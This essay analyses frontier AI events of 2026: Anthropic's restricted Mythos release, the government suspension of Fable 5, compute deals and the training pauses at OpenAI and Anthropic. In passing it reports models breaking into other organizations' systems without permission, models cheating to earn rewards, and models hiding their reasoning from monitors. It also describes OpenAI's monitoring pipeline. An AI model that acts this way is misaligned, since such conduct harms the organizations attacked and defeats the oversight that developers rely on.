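The public learned about the model on March 26 from *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a searchable data store. It wrote in the draft that it had finished training the model, which belonged to a new class, larger and more expensive than its Opus models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release.

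On April 7, Anthropic announced a restricted release through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access, and all of them could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what the company later charged for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, enough for 800 billion output tokens at that price.

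Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break in. Anthropic said it wanted defenders to have a head start and that the model had already found thousands of such flaws. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Landolt and colleagues. They also cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish.

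Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and limits the risks of its models, did not require the restriction. It also concluded there that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy therefore allowed management to sell the model, but management chose not to. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, according to a company risk report, so the company was already benefiting from the model while earning little from it.

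### From 50 organizations to a public version

Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies to the program. The White House opposed the plan because of concerns about security and compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, notes that the chips from Anthropic's new deals would take time to arrive.

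An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That expansion was twice the size of the one the White House had opposed, so Anthropic probably had enough chips for the smaller one.

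On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, automated classifiers block requests in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology, and the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers them instead. Anthropic said at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

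In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic product executive Dianne Na Penn said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

### Nineteen days offline

On June 12, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

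The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

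Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic said none of them had found a way to unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, though it expected someone eventually would. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. So the government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, but only for selected users, much as Anthropic had done in April. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned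 the next day.

OpenAI also made a restricted release that summer. The government had asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The restriction was brief, and by mid-July a version called GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with Fable 5 for ordinary subscribers. Anthropic's later benchmark comparisons include an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI evidently developed a separate version for security work.

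Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in August that politics had become a new bottleneck for AI. He said developers had added overly strict classifiers to reassure regulators, making their public models much less useful. They still used their newest models internally to improve the next ones, so the gap between private and public models was widening, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*.

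### Revenue outruns capacity

*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. OpenAI's investor memo put Anthropic's computing power at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even if Anthropic had doubled that by May, its annualized revenue would have been about $17 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $10.5 billion at OpenAI in 2025. The two companies' revenue figures may not be fully comparable, but the difference suggests that Anthropic was using its chips heavily.

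Because of the shortage, Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions only until June 22, after which subscribers would have to pay for each token. Anthropic said it would make the model a standard part of subscriptions again "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so", according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

Anthropic changed course within weeks and, from July 20, included Fable 5 in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, at 50% of their usage limits. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans still had to buy credits to use the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut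 back its training to free enough chips.

Money was not what held Anthropic back. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October prospectus. Smalera describes three large agreements for new capacity that were public or under negotiation by early June:

| Supplier | Capacity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Exclusive use of Colossus 1 in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, more than $40 billion in total |
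| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, including Amazon's Trainium chips | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google | Google's own chips (TPUs), reportedly for sites in four states | A lease financed by about $36 billion of debt |

Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic as part of its agreement and may add up to $20 billion if Anthropic reaches commercial milestones. Some of Amazon's investment will therefore come back to it as payment for computing.

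Mowshowitz puts the compute commitments in the October prospectus at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, though some of the contracts last up to 20 years. Forlini's figure of $567 billion probably covers fewer of these obligations. Either total is large given that Anthropic's chief executive had warned in February about the danger of ordering too much compute.

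Revenue growth then slowed. Smalera's first-quarter figure of $4.8 billion implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, and Mowshowitz reports $16.8 billion for the third. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew only about 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition, including OpenAI's Astra, and to customers' dislike of several Opus models.

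He also mentions Fable's data retention rules. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that this had a real commercial cost. The safeguards let Anthropic sell the model to the public but made it less attractive to some businesses that could afford it.

### Why a rival would rent out its chips

SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, could have used Colossus 1 to train its own models. An owner gains by renting out a chip if the rent exceeds what it could earn by using the chip itself plus the business it expects to lose by making the tenant a stronger competitor.

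Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month for 220,000 GPUs comes to about $7.80 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, and the 30% price rise in 2026 would bring that to only about $2 to $4. Either Anthropic paid a large premium for chips that were already running, or the contract covers more than Smalera lists.

Anthropic could probably afford such a premium. With more than $5 of revenue per dollar spent on inference, it could pay two to four times the usual price for chips and still cover the cost. The same chips are worth less to a developer with fewer paying customers. If an hour on a chip brings in $3 for its owner and would bring in $10 for another company, any rent between those amounts can benefit both, as long as the owner doesn't lose too much business to the renter.

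That loss falls mainly on the tenant's largest competitors. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter's sales, a developer that rises from 27% to 46% of the market reduces everyone else's share by about a quarter. A competitor with 27% loses 7 percentage points, while a competitor with 3% loses less than 1 point. A small developer would therefore lose much less than OpenAI by renting chips to Anthropic. Anthropic might also have found some of the chips elsewhere, in which case refusing to rent them would have prevented only part of the loss.

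SpaceXAI still gave up a lot. If each GPU in Colossus 1 counts as one H100, the site had about 36% of the company's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. It could support two to five training runs the size of GPT-4.5's at once. Under Greenblatt's formula, a developer's research progress slows by about 18% if it loses 36% of its research compute and keeps the same staff.

In return, SpaceX gets $15 billion a year, which it can spend on newer chips. If those chips arrive soon, the loss to its research is temporary. SpaceX was also preparing to go public, and a three-year contract of this size would have reassured investors.

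Google had more to lose from a stronger Anthropic, because Google DeepMind competes with it directly and could have used the TPUs. But Google also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it benefits when Anthropic does well. Smalera cites a Fortune report that roughly half of Google's and Amazon's recent AI profit gains came from the rising value of their Anthropic shares.

The planned lease also protects Google from much of the financial risk. A separate company borrows the $36 billion, buys the chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. If the chips lose value faster than expected, the loss falls on the lenders and on the chip designer Broadcom, which guarantees part of the chips' value. Google gives up chips its own researchers could have used, but it doesn't have to wait years for Anthropic's payments.

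### Safety, capacity or both

The security expert Bruce Schneier gave some support to both explanations for the restricted release of Mythos Preview. He told the Financial Times that the danger of AI-assisted hacking was real. According to AI Directory, he also said Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand and might not have enough computing power to share the model more widely.

The two explanations lead to different predictions:

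| | If safety was the reason | If capacity was the reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Defenders, with limits on use | Whoever pays the most | Defenders, for cybersecurity only |
| Public version | When safeguards are ready | When the model is cheaper to run or more chips arrive | After new safeguards, a lower price and new contracts for chips |
| Use of the public version | Open, apart from dangerous subjects | Rationed | Dangerous subjects blocked and subscribers' use rationed |
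| Version with fewer safeguards | Stays restricted | Becomes public too | Stayed restricted |

Anthropic's choice of customers fits the safety explanation better than a chip shortage. A developer that is only short of chips can raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve, as DeepSeek did with V4. Anthropic set a high price for Mythos Preview, but it also turned away customers who might have paid that price and didn't let its partners use the model for ordinary programming.

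Later releases give clearer evidence about whether Anthropic restricts models to save chips. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for both. Serving a customer should take about the same amount of compute with either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable as generally available, while only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos. Anthropic can't be restricting Mythos 5.2 to save chips, because customers without access to it can use just as many chips through Fable.

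This test can't settle what happened in April, when Anthropic had no public version with adequate safeguards. In the leaked draft, Anthropic planned a cautious release because of the security risks, but it also called the model expensive to run and not ready for general release. In the system card, it attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cyber capabilities, so there may have been another reason. Anthropic's statement that compute was not a constraint doesn't rule out a shortage, because it concerned access for 70 more companies and a general release would have needed far more chips.

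The quick change in June also has more than one possible explanation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging all existing safeguards insufficient. The price had fallen by 60% in that time, so Anthropic may also have made the model cheaper to run, as it had planned in the draft. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for its stock market listing, when it had an obvious interest in having a new product to sell.

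Anthropic was using most of its compute for research, so if capacity affected the decision in April, the company was giving up sales to protect the development of its next models.

A third, commercial explanation is that Anthropic held the model back to keep open-weight rivals from distilling it, a threat that Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes. Holding a model back also creates publicity. But Anthropic released Fable 5 after nine weeks, which exposed most of the model's abilities to copying. If copying had been its main concern, it would have had good reason to wait longer.

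Some outside experts also thought the security case was strong enough to justify holding the model back. Alex Stamos, who formerly led security at Facebook, called Project Glasswing "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He expected that within about six months open-weight models would find software flaws as well as the leading models, and that every ransomware gang could then use them.

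The evidence suggests that security concerns determined who could use the unrestricted model, while cost and capacity limited how much ordinary customers could use the public one. In April, either constraint would probably have been enough to prevent a general release on normal terms.

### How long defenders need a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit*, a July 2026 paper by Landolt and colleagues, treats the decision of how long to keep a model like Mythos Preview from attackers as a three-player game. The developer moves first and can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks early, or withhold it from both defenders and attackers. A defender and an attacker then race to act on the same software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week.

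The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users install the patch gradually, and all of them have it after nine weeks. The researchers took that figure from data on how long companies need to fix flaws. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. After the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also study it to learn what it fixed.

The probability that an attempt succeeds depends on the AI model. The researchers estimated these probabilities by giving benchmark results to five security experts simulated by GPT-5.1 and averaging their answers.

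| Chance of success per week | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Building an attack | 14% | 26% |
| Building an attack from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing a patch | 29% | 37% |

Mythos Preview improves every step, but it helps attackers more. The effect is easiest to see with a single flaw. A step with a 25% chance of success takes four weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the expected time for each side. With Mythos Preview, the defender needs

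1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks,

where the last week is for shipping the patch. The attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks and finishes about three weeks earlier. If both sides have only Opus 4.6, the attacker takes 11.7 weeks and the defender 13.2, so the attacker's lead is about a week and a half. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone therefore roughly doubles the attacker's lead. If only the defender has it, the defender finishes first, by about a week and a half.

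The developer in the game weighs the harm from attacks against the loss from delay. Each week of attacks on an unpatched flaw counts as a loss of 1, and each week of keeping the model from the public counts as a loss of 0.05. For two flaws, the best policy is to give defenders the model 24 weeks before the public. Compared with an immediate public release, this improves the defender's result by 3.48 and adds a delay loss of 1.2 for the developer, for a net gain of 2.28. Attacks become about a fifth less frequent.

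The recommendation to give defenders early access is more reliable than the recommended number of days. When the researchers varied the estimated probabilities at random, early access for defenders was the best policy in 95% of cases for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But these trials involved one flaw instead of two, and the median delay was only 12 weeks. The researchers also had no data on what a delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and picked one from the middle. A higher cost would shorten the recommended delay.

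Several other assumptions affect the result:

- The defender can see how far the attacker has gotten, which real defenders usually cannot.
- The attacker wants only to cause as much damage as possible and pays nothing for its attacks, so the game overstates the harm.
- All defenders get the model early and no attackers do. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organizations, so most companies that write software had no head start.
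- The developer can't release a version with safeguards. Anthropic did so after nine weeks with Fable 5 and kept the unrestricted version from the public for much longer.

A 24-week delay could greatly reduce the share a model wins. According to the estimates from OpenRouter, a model held back unchanged for that long launches with about 28% of the share it could have won, compared with about 62% after nine weeks. By releasing Fable 5 with safeguards, Anthropic could start earning money from the model long before the 24 weeks ended, while still keeping its most dangerous capabilities from most attackers.

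Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future research, but it may determine how long defenders' head start can last. In their game, attackers have nothing better than Opus 4.6 until the developer releases Mythos Preview. In reality, attackers can switch to any rival model that becomes available. If a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards after nine weeks, defenders would lose their head start, and Anthropic would not help them by waiting another 15 weeks.

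## OpenAI and Anthropic slow their own training in 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers in April 2026 but kept using it in its own research. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted the training of new models after a series of incidents that summer in which their models had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither could count on a lead of more than a few months.

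### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored these runs one at a time under stricter controls.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. A model with critical capabilities can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The finding therefore restricted how OpenAI's own researchers could use Astra, as well as when customers could have it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its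 own models for this reason.

OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also held many research jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and sales to customers continued, according to Fortune (2026).

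OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company had not announced a date earlier, so the length of the delay is unknown. The August 7 decision can't have delayed the release by more than 27 days, though the security work that began in July may have added to the delay.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, this time for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had released that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the update "didn't quite meet the bar". The updated model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

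### The compute that monitoring takes

OpenAI also began to monitor much more of its research. In monitored jobs, automated detectors check every token a model generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. When those systems raise an urgent alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the jobs it monitors. These include training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all work in which Astra uses tools. A spokesperson said customers would not bear the cost of the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors.

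Greenblatt's formula for research progress gives a rough upper limit on the slowdown. If the 20% applied to all of OpenAI's research compute, the same chips could do 83% (1/1.2) as much research as before. With the same staff, progress would slow by about 8%. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because pretraining and many experiments don't involve a model using tools.

### What Anthropic stopped

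On August 14, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). That pause had probably begun before the report came out. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic thought that only part of its training needed better safeguards, but its public position in mid-August made it look less cautious than it was.

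On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted more time to protect the models' trained parameters from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their developers intend. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

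The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior research leads, from building more capable models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). About 150 product engineers had begun moving to security work in April.

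Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. It also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Models already on sale were not affected.

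### Internal use of an unreleased model

A developer that keeps a model from the public can still use it to build a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need 120 days to build the next model with their current tools, and that a newly trained model lets them work 1.5 times as fast. If they have to wait before using it, they start with the old tools and switch later. The wait then delays the next model by

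waiting period × (1 − 1/speed-up),

provided that it ends before the project does.

| When researchers start using the new model | Time to build its successor |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 80 days |
| After 14 days | 85 days |
| After 60 days | 100 days |
| After 90 days | 110 days |
| Never | 120 days |

This calculation does not depend on the date of public release. A developer that released nothing would still finish in 80 days, and perhaps sooner if it gave researchers the chips that customers would have used. A rival with equally good researchers but only the older tools would need 120 days. So holding back a release can protect the public from misuse while the developer's lead grows.

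Anthropic added a rule that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes the full commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic may still use the model for safety research during those two weeks. After that, its researchers may use the model to build stronger ones, even if Anthropic does not release it to the public for months.

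Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for all leading developers. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model. The delay stays fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.

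In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would add about a third of a year. But a wait can be useful even if it hardly slows progress, because testers may find a dangerous fault before the model gets wide access to the company's systems.

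A legally required waiting period also needs a clear starting point, since developers save many versions of a model during training and can use any of them. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version they want to use. The waiting period would start then, and until it ended, developers could use that version only for safety tests. They could keep training it, because a rule that also stopped training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

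### How much AI speeds up AI research

These rules matter more if new models make research much faster, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models of who was leading the work.

The 26% figure, even if accurate, measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research became. If Claude took over that share and needed no help, the same staff could do about 35% more. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be about 18% faster, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. Supervising Claude takes staff time, which would reduce the gain. But the calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead.

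METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of research automation at Anthropic in November. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) calls the assessment substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, even allowing for doubts about METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the same month that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

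Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October, the company reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily. The company attributed an unusually good result from one Gemini 4 model to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on November 29, one of its leaders said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

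The two statements could both be true. AI may have contributed more and more to Gemini while other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Google may also have seen a change between October and late November. But a company has reason to emphasize self-improvement when promoting a model and to play it down when regulators are worried, so a published measurement would be more informative than either statement.

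### Keeping new models inside, or not training them

In November, employees at both companies were asking whether delays were enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

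Some people in these debates wanted the companies to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers worried that models learn to cheat to earn rewards during reinforcement learning, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning from monitoring systems. They disagreed about whether these problems could be solved. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits first.

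An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic's reply is right about the danger of losing control of a model, since unreleased models had caused some of the summer's incidents. Using a model only internally reduces the danger of criminals misusing it and prevents rivals from training on its answers. But it also lets a company build the next model faster, which the employees who wanted to stop training were trying to avoid.

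Keeping every new model internal would also be hard to pay for, since customers who can switch easily would soon leave for rivals' newer models. Mills describes a compromise in which companies would use their strongest models to provide products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the models. That could bring in some revenue, but a company would still have to control a powerful model that worked on customers' problems.

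### The argument against pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It argued in the new version that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe". The company was founded on the same reasoning. Lawfare quotes its view that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

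The argument assumes that rivals will carry on when one company stops, but in August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had paused some training too. OpenAI's pause probably didn't cause Anthropic's, since Anthropic was responding to similar incidents of its own. Employees had also been pressing both companies to act. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

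A pause can also help a company compete for researchers, even when competition for customers doesn't favor caution. Amodei says Anthropic asks new hires who were attracted by one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff by August, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

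Amodei calls this influence on other companies a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence while also encouraging them to be safer. Amodei also acknowledges that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could lose some of its lead without losing all of its influence, which weakens the case against a unilateral pause.

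The argument is stronger against a long pause, because a company that stopped for a year would have little revenue left with which to influence anyone. Amodei therefore wants companies to slow down together, with the government's help because he expects some forms of coordination to be legally difficult. But in the release game described earlier, two firms that agree to release less often can raise their profits at their customers' expense. An agreement to slow down for safety could have the same effect, and the companies would benefit even if they made poor use of the time.

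### What the delays have cost

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30 that slowing down had come at "a real competitive cost". The OpenRouter estimates give a rough idea of how large such a loss could be. The table applies the rates of loss for a developer with 27% of the market to the delays of 2026, assuming that each delay pushed back the company's next release by the same amount of time.

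| Delay | Length | Loss of existing share if only this company slows | Loss if all closed developers slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 6% | 2% |
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra after August 7 | at most 27 days | at most 14% | at most 4% |
| Anthropic's pretraining | at least 42 days | at least 21% | at least 6% |

A company that lost 21% of its share would go from 27% of the market to about 21%. That is consistent with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. It also shows why he wants others to slow down, since the loss from the same delay would be less than a third as large if they did.

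These figures probably overstate how much the companies lost by slowing down, because neither stopped its research. When OpenAI restricted Astra, it moved most of the chips to other models, and its total chip use in the workloads it analyzed fell by only about 2%. In mid-August, experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). More experiments don't necessarily mean more progress, though, and OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

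OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers by releasing GPT-6 Astra late. On September 11, eight days after the release, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. An earlier launch would have brought in a few more weeks of revenue, but OpenAI would have run into the same shortage sooner.

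OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue when it paused training. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, according to 第一财经's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). If the pause had driven customers away, Anthropic should have been among the first to benefit. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to competition from Astra. Other factors also affect Anthropic's revenue, including its shortage of chips, so this is only weak evidence that the pause drove few customers away.

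Both companies continued to release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Customers saw no long gap between releases to suggest that either company had slowed down. Google, meanwhile, continued to update Gemini and did not announce a comparable delay.

The costs may appear later. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect the releases after those. Anthropic's delayed model will not begin pretraining until January 2027, so sales in 2026 can't reflect that decision. Investors did not seem worried. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed,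 but investors who expected Anthropic to lose a fifth of its market share because of the delay would probably have sold.

### Critics of the pauses

Many critics think the delays are too short to matter. Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic will need six more generations of Claude once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and Gould and Bostock estimate the total delay at less than half that.

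In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but disagrees about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

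Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about what researchers could do with extra time. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behavior that researchers needed to study. He thinks current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them in a year or two. If Lifland is right that the problem will take much longer to solve, a delay of a few weeks will make little difference unless it leads to a larger agreement. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point about OpenAI in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), saying that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

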